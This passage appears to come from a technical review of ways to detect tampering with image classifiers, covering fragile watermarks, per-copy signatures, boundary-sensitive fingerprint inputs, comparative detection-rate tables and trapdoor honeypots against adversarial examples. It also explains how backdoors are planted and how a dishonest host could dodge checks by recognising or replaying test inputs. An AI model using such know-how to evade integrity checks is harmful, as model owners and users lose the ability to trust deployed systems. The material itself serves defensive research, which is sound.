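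Zhu and colleagues tested ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the larger ResNet50 on Caltech101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object. The mark lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on the first two. On Caltech101, the unmarked network scored 94.46% and the marked ones between 94.23% and 94.49%. They then fine-tuned the marked networks on five sets of images:

- the original training photographs
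- fresh photographs from the same source
- photographs with dozens of wrong labels
- photographs with an ordinary backdoor
- photographs with a backdoor whose poisoned examples keep their correct labels

The poisoned sets for CIFAR-10 contained 75 bad images, equal to 0.15% of the training set. The share of triggers that the networks labeled correctly fell under all five kinds of fine-tuning, and fell fastest under the three poisoned sets. Robust marks in the same networks were much less affected. When Zhu and colleagues retrained only the last layer on Caltech101, the share fluctuated instead of falling steadily.

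These results show that the mark reacts to fine-tuning, but not what share of attacks a check would catch, because Zhu and colleagues report average trigger accuracy over time. They also didn't test pruning, quantization or bit flips. Random-looking trigger images stand out among photographs of road signs, so a dishonest host could recognise them and answer them with an untouched copy of the model.

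*Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks* (2024) extends the method from classifiers to networks that turn one image into another.

### A different signature for every copy

An owner who ships the same model to many customers may also want to know which copy is answering. *DeepAuth* (Lao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives each copy its own signature, meaning a pattern of answers to certain inputs, not a cryptographic signature.

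The method makes its trigger inputs, called key samples, from ordinary images. It alters each image step by step until the model mislabels it, as an attacker would when making an adversarial example, but keeps only images that have moved far from the original. From these, it selects the ones that produce activity inside the model least like the activity ordinary images produce. Finally, it adjusts each image until the model's raw scores for the right and wrong labels differ by less than 0.0005, which puts the image almost exactly on the decision boundary.

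For each copy, Lao and colleagues choose ten key samples and retrain the model until it gives them the label of the original image again. This retraining alone could push the boundary much further than necessary, so they also train on the images from one step before and one step after each key sample, keeping both labels unchanged. The boundary ends up just past the key sample, close enough for a small change to the model to move it back. A trusted server stores each copy's key samples with their expected labels.

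Researchers made 1,024 marked copies of a classifier for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 1,024 of a CIFAR-10 classifier. At least 99.8% of the chosen key samples switched labels as intended. When the researchers fine-tuned the last layer, no altered copy gave all the expected answers. On ImageNet, the signature disappeared within five epochs (passes through the fine-tuning data).

The check detected backdoors less consistently. No backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier passed, even when Lao and colleagues tolerated 40% wrong answers. Among the backdoored digit classifiers, 2.0% passed when the check required every answer to be right, and 23.9% passed when it tolerated 30% wrong answers. An owner who allows some errors to avoid false alarms could therefore miss many backdoors in simple models.

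Lao and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to the model but does not know the key samples. In their protocol, however, the server sends key samples to the party it is checking. A dishonest customer could save them with the correct answers, tamper with the model, and replay the answers at the next check. To prevent this, the owner would need new key samples for each check and would have to record the correct answers before shipping the customer's copy of the model.

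### Forged marks as a problem of proof

Forged marks hardly matter to an owner who only runs private checks because, as Lao and colleagues point out, the server compares the answers with its own record, and a stranger's mark will not match it. Forged marks become a problem when a third party has to decide who is telling the truth.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes two ways to create a false claim of ownership. In ownership piracy, a thief retrains the stolen model on his own trigger set. In an ambiguity attack, he leaves the model unchanged and adjusts ordinary images until the model gives them the labels he wants. He can then present a working trigger set, just as the owner can. Boenisch adds a simpler case, in which a thief recovers the original trigger set and can claim it because nothing ties it to its owner.

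Adi and colleagues tested piracy, in which a thief adds his own mark to a stolen network, by embedding a second set of 100 triggers in a marked network and fine-tuning it again. The original set survived, but accuracy on the new set dropped sharply. A thief can avoid this comparison by not fine-tuning, so the dates of the marks matter more. *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024), which concerns marks in training datasets, notes that an owner without a cryptographic timestamp cannot prove that his mark came first.

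Even a timestamp may not settle an ownership dispute. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) describes an accuser who prepares triggers on his own model and commits to them before the victim commits to anything. If those triggers also work on the victim's model, the accuser has the older claim. Adi and colleagues' security proof excludes this by assuming that an unmarked model labels meaningless images at random. But independently trained networks often make the same mistakes, which an accuser can exploit.

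An owner who accuses a host of tampering must also show that the model gave the listed answers when it was delivered. A commitment to the list does not show this, because the owner could have committed to answers the model never gave. A third party could provide the missing evidence by testing the triggers on the model at delivery and recording the model's digest.

*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2026) describes a defence against forgery for robust watermarks in a model's weights. In the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, a forger can choose any message and then calculate a secret table that extracts it from the weights. Yao and colleagues require the message to be a hash of the table, so every change to the table also changes the message it must produce.

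The message also determines which weights carry it. The owner writes the message repeatedly alongside the list of weights, keeps the weights next to a 1, and then repeats this with the kept weights. With 16 weights and the message 1010, two rounds leave weights 1, 5, 9 and 13. A rival with the message 0110 gets weights 3, 6, 11 and 14, so embedding that message does not directly overwrite the owner's.

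In their tests, a forger matched every bit under the scheme of Uchida and colleagues but only about 49% under the new scheme, about what guessing would give. The comparison favours the new scheme because they optimised the forgery against the Uchida scheme but tried ten random forgeries against the new one, where they considered optimisation infeasible. They accept a claim only if at least 88.29% of 256 bits match, which a random forgery would achieve less than once in 2<sup>128</sup> attempts.

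They also tried to overwrite the mark with a rival message that counted 1,000 times as much in the loss. All the original bits survived, compared with 53.9% under the older scheme. A tenfold increase in the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, left 92.18% of the bits intact and lowered accuracy by about two points. Another tenfold increase left only 50.78% of the bits matching, but accuracy fell to 75.2%. An attacker might find a rate in between that removes the mark with a smaller loss of accuracy.

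Yao and colleagues argue that if a rival only adds a second watermark, the owner can still produce a version of the model with just the first, while the rival cannot produce one with just the second. This argument assumes a trusted verifier, and it settles only who owns the model, not whether anyone has altered it.

### A signature checker beside the network

In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra run a digital signature verifier alongside the classifier and let the verifier override the classifier's answer. This requires no retraining.

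The watermark uses 100 pictures of handwritten digits, and a keyed hash assigns each one a deliberately wrong label. The owner signs each picture with a private key and gives the signatures to an auditor. If a query includes a valid signature, the program returns the assigned label. Otherwise, it returns the classifier's answer. On CIFAR-10, an auditor with the signatures got all 100 assigned labels, while someone without them got 14.

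The authentication protocol gives users with a valid key the classifier's real answers and gives everyone else scrambled ones. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.26% with the right key and 9.91% without it, and on ImageNet it was 80.11% with the key and 0.09% without it. One part of the design is questionable because the user sends the secret signing key with the query and the system produces the signature, so whoever runs the system can see the key. Users normally sign on their own machines and send only the signature.

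The security proofs assume that nobody can forge signatures, that the signing key stays secret, and that outsiders have only black-box access. Under these assumptions, Ngo and colleagues prove that the watermark survives any change to the classifier. The proof also assumes that the signature checker stays intact, but a thief with the model's files could delete it.

The same proof makes the watermark useless for detecting tampering. A host could replace the classifier with a different one, leave the signature checker in place, and still return every prepared label correctly. Authentication doesn't help either, because it controls who can use the model without checking the classifier's weights.

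Ngo and colleagues measured running time only for an attack that hides a signature in an image's pixels. Extracting the signature took up to 25.8 times as long as the computation in ResNet-18. The watermark and authentication protocols do not need this step, so the figure does not apply to them, and Ngo and colleagues report no timings for those protocols.

### Retraining, accuracy and a deliberate backdoor

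A fragile mark responds to the owner's updates the same way it responds to an attacker's, so the owner has to embed the mark again and record new answers after every update. With DeepAuth, the owner has to do this for every copy. Each embedding takes fairly little compute, an average of 14 to 131 passes over a small batch, but the work grows with the number of customers. The owner also has to keep a register of who holds which copy, and privacy law may apply to that register if the customers are individuals.

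Training secret triggers into a model can change some of its predictions even when its accuracy stays almost the same. On CIFAR-10, DeepAuth changed between 2.1% and 2.4% of the predictions but changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, because about as many predictions became right as became wrong. Two customers with differently marked copies could therefore get different labels for the same photograph. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 0.92% to 1.57%, which may be more than an owner would accept for a tampering check.

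A trigger-based mark is also a backdoor, put there by the model's owner. The danger is small with the abstract images of Adi and colleagues, because someone who learns the list gets the chosen answers only for those images, whereas a backdoor triggered by a sticker could work on every stop sign. But a customer who scans the model for backdoors may find the mark and have no way to tell it from an attacker's. If the customer then retrains the model to remove it, a fragile mark will break and the owner will see signs of tampering. The owner can avoid this by telling customers that the model contains a mark, without revealing the triggers, but customers then have to trust that it contains no other backdoor.

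## Sensitive inputs found without changing the model

An owner can search a finished model for inputs whose answers would change if the model were altered slightly. The owner records the model's answers to these sensitive inputs, later sends the same inputs to the host, and compares the replies. The search doesn't change the weights, so every prediction stays the same, whereas training in secret triggers can change some predictions. This line of work began with He and colleagues. Most later methods try to make each input more likely to reveal a change when the host returns only the top label.

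### Inputs with a large derivative

Let *f*(*W*, *x*) be the model's output for the input *x* when its weights are *W*, and let *dW* be the tamperer's change to the weights. If the change is small,

*f*(*W* + *dW*, *x*) = *f*(*W*, *x*) + (∂*f*/∂*W*) *dW* + …

For each weight, the derivative ∂*f*/∂*W* gives the change in the output per unit change in that weight. The dots stand for terms in the square and higher powers of *dW*, which are negligible when *dW* is small. The owner doesn't know *dW*, but can choose an *x* for which the derivative is large.

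A network has millions of weights, so the owner needs a single number to maximise. Suppose that the changes to the weights are independent, average zero, and all have the same variance σ². The expected squared change in the output is then approximately

σ² [(∂*f*/∂*W*<sub>1</sub>)² + (∂*f*/∂*W*<sub>2</sub>)² + …],

so the owner looks for an input with a large sum of squared derivatives. He and colleagues start from an ordinary image and limit how far the search may alter it, so that the result still looks like a normal query.

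The three-weight traffic-sign classifier's score was 2*r* + 1*c* + 0*t* − 1.5, so its derivatives with respect to the weights are *r*, *c* and *t*. The sum of their squares is largest when all three equal 1, which describes a bright, perfectly eight-sided sign with a full sticker. If a tamperer changes the sticker's weight from 0 to −5, this sign's score drops from 1.5 to −3.5 and its label flips. The owner detects the backdoor without guessing that a sticker triggers it. The faded stop sign did not reveal this change because its derivative with respect to the sticker's weight is zero.

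Every layer of a real network can have the same blind spot. In most image classifiers, a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative. If an input to the network leaves that total well below zero, small changes to the weights into or out of the neuron don't affect the network's answer. One input can therefore be used to detect small changes only in the weights around the neurons it activates, however large its derivative.

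He and colleagues deal with this by choosing the inputs as a set, with an algorithm they call Maximum Active-Neuron Cover. Suppose input A activates neurons 1 to 4, input B activates neurons 1, 2, 3 and 5, and input C activates only neurons 5 and 6. An owner limited to two queries might start with A. C is then a better second input than B because it adds two new neurons, even though B activates more in total. In a later comparison of methods, *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2024) applied this selection to batches of 100 candidates and kept ten from each.

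Gao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection*, object that the method increases the derivative only for weights chosen in advance, and the owner cannot know which weights a tamperer will change. Covering all the neurons would solve this but is difficult in deep networks with many labels.

The search is also slow, because it must compute how the derivative with respect to the weights changes as the pixels change. Bai and colleagues needed 152 seconds per input for ResNet152, an image classifier with 58 million weights. Other researchers have tried symbolic constraint solvers on the same optimisation problem, or Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one.

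### Inputs near a decision boundary

A large derivative makes the output change a lot when someone tampers with the model, and the owner can see this if the host returns probabilities. If the host returns only the top label, the owner can see the change only when it is large enough to alter that label.

Suppose a classifier has the weights (1, −1), so its score is the first input number minus the second. It outputs "stop" if the score is positive and "speed limit" if it is negative. If someone lowers the first weight to 0.98, the score for the input (3, 1) falls from 2 to 1.94 and the label stays "stop", but the score for (1.01, 1) falls from 0.01 to about −0.01 and the label changes to "speed limit".

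The derivative with respect to the first weight is 3 for the first input and 1.01 for the second. The first input's score therefore moved about three times as far, but only the second input's label changed. Dividing an input's score by its derivative gives how far the first weight must fall before the label changes. That distance is 0.67 for (3, 1) but only 0.0099 for (1.01, 1). An owner can find a more sensitive input by looking for a smaller score, a larger derivative, or both.

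Whether an input reveals the change also depends on the direction of the change. If the tamperer raises the first weight to 1.02, the score of (1.01, 1) rises to 0.03 and its label stays the same. The score of (0.99, 1), which is on the other side of the boundary, rises from −0.01 to about 0.01, so its label flips. Testing both inputs therefore detects a change in either direction.

### Making the probabilities even

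At a decision boundary, a classifier gives at least two labels the same probability. An owner can therefore look for boundary inputs by adjusting an image until the model's probabilities are as even as possible. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification*, got this idea from photographs that a network repeatedly learns and forgets during training. The network's probabilities were more even for these photographs than for easy ones.

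The method starts with a training photograph and calculates the variance of the network's predicted probabilities. It then works out whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the variance, and moves every pixel by a tiny fixed amount. The printed formula moves the pixels in the direction that increases the variance, but the rest of the paper makes clear that the aim is to reduce it. After up to 10,000 steps, a network that had confidently chosen one of ten labels was unsure among all ten. The changes were hard to see in small colour photographs but obvious in images of handwritten digits.

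The name "decision-based" is misleading, because in work on adversarial examples it usually means that the attacker sees only the model's final decision. Yin and colleagues' method needs all the probabilities and the derivative of their variance with respect to every pixel, which a prediction service does not normally return. An owner with a copy of the model can calculate both, and the later check needs only the top label.

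The earlier *Neural Network Fragile Watermarking with No Model Performance Degradation* (Yin, Yin and Zhang, 2022) trains a second network, an image generator, to produce the inputs. The generator turns lists of random numbers into images for the classifier, and a secret key specifies the label each image should get.

Training the generator minimises the loss that Zhu and colleagues used for fragile triggers, with *a* in place of α as the weight on making the probabilities even. Here, the classifier stays fixed and the generator changes. For one finished image, the classifier gave the chosen label a probability of about 25% and five others about 15% each.

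The key adds little secrecy in the experiments because it cycles through the labels in order. A host could easily guess the key, though the host would still not know the images. Yin and colleagues say they only query the classifier, but ordinary training of the generator would also need derivatives calculated through the classifier.

They made 100 images this way and fine-tuned the last layer of a ResNet18 classifier for 60 epochs. With *a* = 1, every image kept its label throughout, so the check would have missed the tampering. With *a* = 100, an average of 56% kept their labels, and with *a* = 800, only 26% did. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, they raised *a* to 4,000, and an average of 68% kept their labels, with a high of 97%. At that high, an owner who sent all 100 images would still have seen three wrong labels, but one who sent five at random would have had only about a 14% chance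 of seeing any.

Bai and colleagues' method, Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting (IBSF), looks for points where a chosen number of labels tie. From an ordinary image, it takes the *K* most likely labels and increases their partial entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log *p*<sub>i</sub>,

where the sum covers only those *K* labels. For three or more labels, the maximum is at a probability of 1/*K* each. For two, it is at about 37% each, with the remaining 26% shared among other labels, but the top two still tie. The owner needs the weights to run the search, which limits the total change to the image.

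An input should be more sensitive to tampering when more labels tie for the top. If *K* labels tie exactly and tampering is equally likely to favour any of them, the original top label stays on top with probability 1/*K*. The chance that the top label changes is then 50% for two labels and 90% for ten.

Bai and colleagues offer a proof of the same conclusion, but it does not show that tampering flips more labels as *K* increases. They measure sensitivity as the cross-entropy between the predictions before and after tampering, and assume that the changes in the probabilities average zero. Under this assumption, their measure equals the entropy of the original prediction, which does increase with *K* but would be the same without any tampering.

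Their experiments are better evidence. They fine-tuned the last layer of a ResNet20 classifier to mislabel one chosen photograph from CIFAR-10. One IBSF input detected this change 35.7% of the time with two tied labels and 65.2% of the time with ten. In another test, an attacker retrained the model while preserving its answers to 1,000 leaked inputs. Afterward, those inputs detected nothing, but the detection rate of 1,000 fresh ones had fallen by only about 10%, so an owner benefits from keeping some inputs in reserve.

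### Steep boundaries and matched pairs

An input close to a decision boundary may not reveal tampering if that boundary barely moves when the weights change. AID, which Aramoon, Chen and Qu published in 2021, tries to avoid this problem by looking for inputs that are close to a boundary and also activate many neurons, a criterion called neuron coverage. To find inputs near a boundary, it evens out the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities, according to Bai and colleagues. Gao and colleagues say in their survey that the search for neuron coverage can make AID too slow for large models.

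Gao, Tang and colleagues look for inputs with high raw scores at the output instead of using the neuron search. The derivative with respect to a weight depends on the activity that the weight multiplies, just as the derivative with respect to the first weight of the traffic-sign classifier is *r*. They assume that high output scores come with high activity earlier in the network. This isn't guaranteed for every layer, but the method is quick. For 150 inputs to ResNet152, 1,000 steps took 185 seconds, compared with 430 for AID.

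Making 102 labels tie is hard, so Gao and colleagues first combine the model's outputs into two scores, using an extra layer generated from a user's secret key. The search starts from random pixels and makes the two scores equal while keeping them high. It then moves the image across the boundary in very small steps and saves the last image before the boundary and the first one after it. The model passes only if both images keep their labels.

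The owner can apply this design's extra layer to the host's replies only if they include all the model's outputs, not just the top label. The images also have to arrive almost exactly as the owner made them. In two of the three networks tested, the final steps changed each pixel by a millionth of its range. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels per colour, which is about 4,000 times coarser, so saving the two images in this format would usually make them identical.

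Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SDBF*, also look for a steep part of the boundary, but for hosts that return only the top label. Their search minimises

Var(*y*) − λ‖*y*‖,

where *y* is the list of the *K* highest raw scores and ‖*y*‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of the squares. The first part makes the scores equal, the second makes them large, and λ sets the balance.

Suppose two labels tie at a raw score of 2 for one image and 20 for another. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so both images are on the boundary. If tampering lowers all the weighted contributions to one label by 1%, its score falls by 0.02 for the first image and by 0.2 for the second. The second image is more likely to reveal the change if harmless rounding hides very small differences. Bai and colleagues also spread their inputs over the boundary, because tampering may move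 one part of it but not another.

### A search by queries and a search against practice attacks

PublicCheck (Wang and others, 2023) makes its inputs using only queries to the model. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The owner alters the code in small steps until the classifier gives the rebuilt image a different label, and keeps images from near that point. A trusted third party can distribute these images so that any user of the service can run the check.

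Bai and colleagues see little use in making the inputs without access to the weights, which the model's owner already has. They also warn that someone who can only query a model cannot be sure it is still the original, and might record a tampered model's answers as the correct ones. PublicCheck's rebuilt images can look odd, and in one example the area around a wolf's eye was distorted.

MiSentry (2024) directly measures disagreement between a model and altered copies of it. The owner makes the copies, then adjusts an image so that their predictions differ as much as possible from the original's (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, 2026). The owner doesn't have to decide which derivative or boundary matters, but the result depends on how closely the practice alterations resemble the real attack. MiSentry also keeps the entropy of the model's prediction within the range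 for ordinary images, to make the inputs less conspicuous. This matters because extra sensitivity can itself help a host recognise test inputs, as Hoque and colleagues prove.

Later papers call the method of He and colleagues SSF, for sensitive-sample fingerprinting.

| Method | What the search optimises | What the owner needs to make the inputs | What the check needs from the host |
|---|---|---|---|
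| SSF (2019) | Large derivatives in the weights, then neuron coverage | Weights | Top label, though probabilities reveal more |
| AID (2021) | Even raw scores and many active neurons | Weights | Top label |
| Keyed generator (2022) | Labels that match a key, with even probabilities | Probabilities and, in ordinary training, derivatives through the classifier | Top label |
| PublicCheck (2023) | Closeness to a change of label | Queries and an autoencoder | Top label |
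| Decision-based (2023) | Even probabilities | Probabilities and their derivatives in the pixels | Top label |
| Paired samples (2024) | Two equal, high scores, then one image on each side of the boundary | Raw scores and derivatives in the pixels | All outputs |
| IBSF (2024) | A tie among *K* labels | Weights | Top label |
| MiSentry (2024) | Disagreement with altered copies | Weights and a set of altered copies | Top label |
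| SDBF (2025) | A tie among *K* labels with high raw scores | Weights | Top label |

### Detection rates by kind of tampering

Papers can report very different rates for the same method. Yin and colleagues report that 75% of their decision-based inputs changed labels when they fine-tuned a ResNet50 CIFAR-10 classifier at a learning rate of 0.00001. Gao, Tang and colleagues tested the same method on a ResNet18 CIFAR-10 classifier at the same learning rate and got 31%. The networks and other aspects of the fine-tuning differed, and either could explain the gap.

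Hoque and colleagues compare five methods under the same conditions. They paired each of three networks (ResNet-50, MobileNetV3 and ViT-B/16) with each of three photograph datasets (CIFAR-100, GTSRB traffic signs and ImageNet). For each of the nine pairs, they made five models for each of six kinds of tampering and tested 500 inputs per method, plus 500 ordinary photographs. The rates below are the percent chance that a single query returns a changed label, averaged over the nine pairs.

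| Tampering | SSF | PublicCheck | MiSentry | IBSF | SDBF | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of the last layer | 0.01 | 2.46 | 0.50 | 15.47 | 21.36 | 0.24 |
| Targeted attack on one photograph | 18.88 | 5.61 | 4.48 | 13.19 | 18.95 | 0.86 |
| Backdoor | 30.61 | 49.76 | 38.71 | 76.25 | 79.42 | 6.44 |
| Up to five bit flips | 0.03 | 25.74 | 10.02 | 47.24 | 48.01 | 2.33 |
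| Quantization to 4–8 bits | 18.76 | 51.72 | 43.02 | 61.04 | 66.39 | 21.09 |
| Pruning of 5–40% of weights | 9.68 | 40.84 | 28.06 | 61.39 | 62.04 | 11.61 |
| Average | 12.99 | 29.35 | 20.80 | 45.76 | 49.36 | 7.09 |

SDBF had the highest detection rate for all six kinds of tampering, though it only just beat SSF on the targeted attack. It detected backdoors most easily, because planting one meant fine-tuning the whole network. This disturbs many decision boundaries, even though accuracy on clean images fell by at most three percentage points. Fine-tuning the last layer was much harder to detect, because Hoque and colleagues stopped as soon as one test prediction changed, or after 5,000 steps. They also chose bit flips to change as few predictions as possible, yet nearly half of the SDBF inputs still changed labels.

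SSF did worse than ordinary photographs in four of the six rows, although He and colleagues had reported that it detected more than 99% of attacks with fewer than ten queries. The version that Hoque and colleagues tested maximises derivatives only for the last layer and judges the result by the top label alone. A large derivative doesn't help much if the score is far from zero, as with the input (3, 1).

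The other methods may also do better or worse when implemented by their designers. Hoque and colleagues adapted the released code for SSF and PublicCheck and wrote their own versions of SDBF and MiSentry. They stored all images with 8 bits per colour, as normal image files do, so their tests fairly represent what a host would receive. Bai and colleagues reported that five IBSF inputs detected every tampered model in their tests, including those changed by targeted attacks, when *K* was large enough. They used smaller networks for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and CIFAR-10 has a tenth as many labels as CIFAR-100.

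Gao, Tang and colleagues compare their pairs with AID and the decision-based method. They fine-tuned the models at a learning rate of 0.00001 and planted the backdoors with ten marked images. In this table, "one" is the percentage of changes detected with a single query, and "two" is the percentage detected by at least one of two queries.

| Tampering | Network and photographs | AID, one / two | Decision-based, one / two | Matched pair, two |
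|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 61.6 / 85.4 | 62.5 / 86.1 | 99.6 |
| Backdoor | VGG16, GTSRB | 47.8 / 74.9 | 46.5 / 73.7 | 92.6 |
| Backdoor | ResNet152, Flowers102 | 29.3 / 48.5 | 27.5 / 47.6 | 99.2 |
| Fine-tuning | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 25.4 / 50.7 | 31.2 / 51.7 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning | VGG16, GTSRB | 51.0 / 72.2 | 47.3 / 76.0 | 97.6 |
| Fine-tuning | ResNet152, Flowers102 | 27.4 / 36.3 | 13.8 / 33.6 | 99.99 |
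| Quantization to 8 bits | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 34.0 / 64.0 | 28.7 / 54.7 | 44.7 |
| Quantization to 8 bits | VGG16, GTSRB | 58.7 / 83.3 | 59.3 / 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Quantization to 8 bits | ResNet152, Flowers102 | 33.3 / 50.7 | 33.3 / 64.0 | 49.3 |

The matched pairs were far better than two unmatched inputs at detecting backdoors and fine-tuning, but worse at detecting quantization. On CIFAR-10, one image from a matched pair detected quantization 41.3% of the time, and the second image raised this by only about three points, compared with 24 if the two had been independent. Gao and colleagues suggest that the other methods detected quantization better because their pairs combined unrelated inputs.

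The pairs also detected 78% of changes on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning at a learning rate of one billionth, which didn't change the label of any ordinary photograph. Harmless rounding differences may also change the labels of images that close to the boundary. Gao and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate, so an owner would have to test the pairs on untampered copies running on the host's type of hardware before relying on them.

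### How sensitivity saves queries

If tampering changes the label of each input with probability *p*, and the changes are independent, the chance that *n* queries reveal it is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Five queries catch the change 92% of the time when *p* = 0.4, but only about 10% when *p* = 0.02. To reach 99%, the owner needs ten queries in the first case and 228 in the second. Hosts usually charge for each query, so the owner can run a ten-query check far more often than one that takes hundreds.

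The owner may not want to raise an alarm over a single changed label, which rounding could have caused. Hoque and colleagues calculate how many queries it takes to see ten changes. At the average rates in their comparison, and if the host answers honestly, this takes about 20 SDBF inputs or 141 ordinary photographs. SDBF inputs have a smaller advantage for heavy compression. Quantization changed the labels of 21% of ordinary photographs, so an owner worried only about quantization could expect ten changes from about 47 photographs or 15 SDBF inputs.

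The formula assumes that inputs detect tampering independently of each other. Inputs near the same stretch of boundary violate this assumption, but it is reasonable for a given tampered model if the owner draws inputs at random from a large pool. In the backdoor test on CIFAR-10, a single AID input had a detection rate of 61.6%. The formula predicts 85.3% for two inputs, and Gao and colleagues measured 85.4%.

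A second problem remains even with random draws, because *p* depends on the attack. Suppose that half of all attacks change the model's outputs on 80% of the owner's inputs and the other half change none. The average *p* is 0.4, for which the formula gives 92% detection with five queries. But five queries catch nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so the actual rate is about 50%, and more queries of the same kind cannot raise it above 50%. Using an average *p* from the comparison can therefore make a check look better than it is. Detecting the remaining attacks requires different inputs, which is the purpose of covering more neurons or more of the boundary.

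## Trapdoors planted to attract an attacker

A check based on sensitive inputs misses any attack that changes none of their labels, and the owner cannot know in advance which attack to expect. A defender can instead try to influence what the attacker targets. Operators of computer networks have long done this with honeypots, which are decoy machines that look easy to break into and that no honest user has a reason to contact. A trapdoor is a weakness planted inside a neural network for the same purpose.

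Planted trapdoors only work against attackers who search for a weakness, such as someone making an adversarial example or looking for the few bits in memory that do the most damage when flipped. Researchers have built trapdoors for both kinds of attacker. Trapdoors do not work against a host that prunes a model to save money, because the host is not looking for a weakness.

### A faint pattern with a wrong label

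Shan and colleagues make each trapdoor from a pattern and a mask. The pattern δ is random noise, and the mask *m* sets how much of it to mix into each pixel of a photograph *x*:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *m*δ.

They usually set *m* to 0.1 inside a few small squares and to zero everywhere else. A pixel of brightness 200, mixed with noise of 50, becomes 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 50 = 185. To protect a single label, they put one 6-by-6-pixel square in the bottom right corner. To protect every label, they give each one its own five smaller squares, placed at random. Either design changes less than 5% of the pixels in a 32-by-32-pixel photograph of a traffic sign.

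Suppose the owner wants to catch attackers who make other signs look like speed limits to the classifier. The owner adds the pattern to random photographs of other signs, labels these copies "speed limit", and trains the network on them together with the clean photographs. Training minimises

ℓ(*y*, *F*(*x*)) + λ ℓ(*y*<sub>t</sub>, *F*(*x* + Δ)),

where ℓ is the loss, *F* is the network, *y* is the correct label, *y*<sub>t</sub> is the protected label, and *x* + Δ is the photograph with the trapdoor mixed in. The first term teaches the network to label clean photographs correctly, the second teaches it to answer "speed limit" whenever the pattern is present, and λ sets the balance between them. To protect every label, the owner replaces the second term with a sum over all the wrong labels, each with its own pattern.

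To make the network read a stop sign as a speed limit, an attacker typically adjusts the pixels in small steps that each lower the loss for "speed limit". These steps are likely to lead to the trapdoor. The resulting image doesn't have to contain the owner's squares of noise, but it should cause similar activity inside the network.

### The signature and the threshold

After training, the owner runs many trapdoored photographs through the network and records the activity just before the step that produces the probabilities. The average of these recordings is the trapdoor's signature, *S*. When a new input arrives, a filter compares its activity *g*(*x*) with the signature by computing their cosine similarity:

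cos(*g*(*x*), *S*) = *g*(*x*) · *S* / (‖*g*(*x*)‖ ‖*S*‖).

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths as vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose the signature for "speed limit" is (0, 3, 4). A genuine speed-limit sign that produces the activity (4, 3, 0) has a similarity of 9/25, or 0.36. A doctored stop sign that produces (1, 6, 8) has a similarity of about 0.995, even though its activity is about twice as strong as the signature. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter would accept the genuine sign and flag the doctored one. When every label has a trapdoor, the filter compares each input only with the signature for the label the network chose.

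The owner sets the threshold using ordinary photographs. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the owner could measure the similarity for 1,000 of them, sort the results from lowest to highest, and put the threshold at the 950th, so that the 50 photographs above it would be false alarms. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but lets more adversarial examples through.

A false positive rate of 5% is high for a busy service. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial and the filter catches 95% of those, only about one alarm in 54 is genuine. The filter also has to examine every user's input, which can raise legal questions about privacy.

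### What the theorems prove

Shan and colleagues support the design with two theorems. The first applies when adding the trapdoor to any photograph makes the network choose the protected label with a probability of at least 1 − μ, where μ is small. In that case, an adversarial example that produces internal activity in the network very similar to that of the trapdoored photograph will also get that label with at least the same probability.

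The second theorem covers the case where the attacker uses photographs from outside the limited collection on which the owner trained the trapdoor. Let ρ be an upper limit on how much the owner's and attacker's collections can differ in the probability of any event. The attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − (μ + ρ). If the trapdoor works on 97% of the owner's photographs (μ = 0.03) and ρ is 0.05, the attack has at least a 92% chance of success. The owner can reduce ρ by training the trapdoor on a larger and more varied collection.

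Both theorems assume that an attack resembles the trapdoor, which is the similarity the filter checks for, and show that such an attack will succeed. They don't show that a successful attack must resemble the trapdoor. In the abstract, Shan and colleagues claim to have proved that trapdoors make attacks resemble them. But in their analysis they acknowledge that an attacker need not follow a trapdoor, and they rely on experiments to show how often attackers do.

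The proof also has a gap because it treats two lists of activity with a high cosine similarity as nearly equal. Such lists can point in the same direction but have very different lengths, as in the example of the doctored stop sign.

### Six attacks that did not know about the trapdoor

Shan and colleagues tested networks for MNIST digits, GTSRB traffic signs, CIFAR-10 photographs and faces (YouTube Face). They attacked each network with six standard methods:

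- FGSM, which changes the image in a single step
- PGD, which takes many small steps
- CW and Elastic Net, which also try to keep the total change small
- BPDA, which gets around defences that hide the network's derivatives
- SPSA, which needs no derivatives

With the filter off, nearly all the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, with or without trapdoors in the network. The table shows the results with a trapdoor for every label and a false alarm rate of 5%.

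| Dataset | Labels | Accuracy without trapdoors | Accuracy with trapdoors | Lowest and highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99.2% | 98.6% | 94.1–100% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 97.3% | 96.3% | 95.6–98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 94.0–100% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 99.4% | 98.8% | 94.8–100% |

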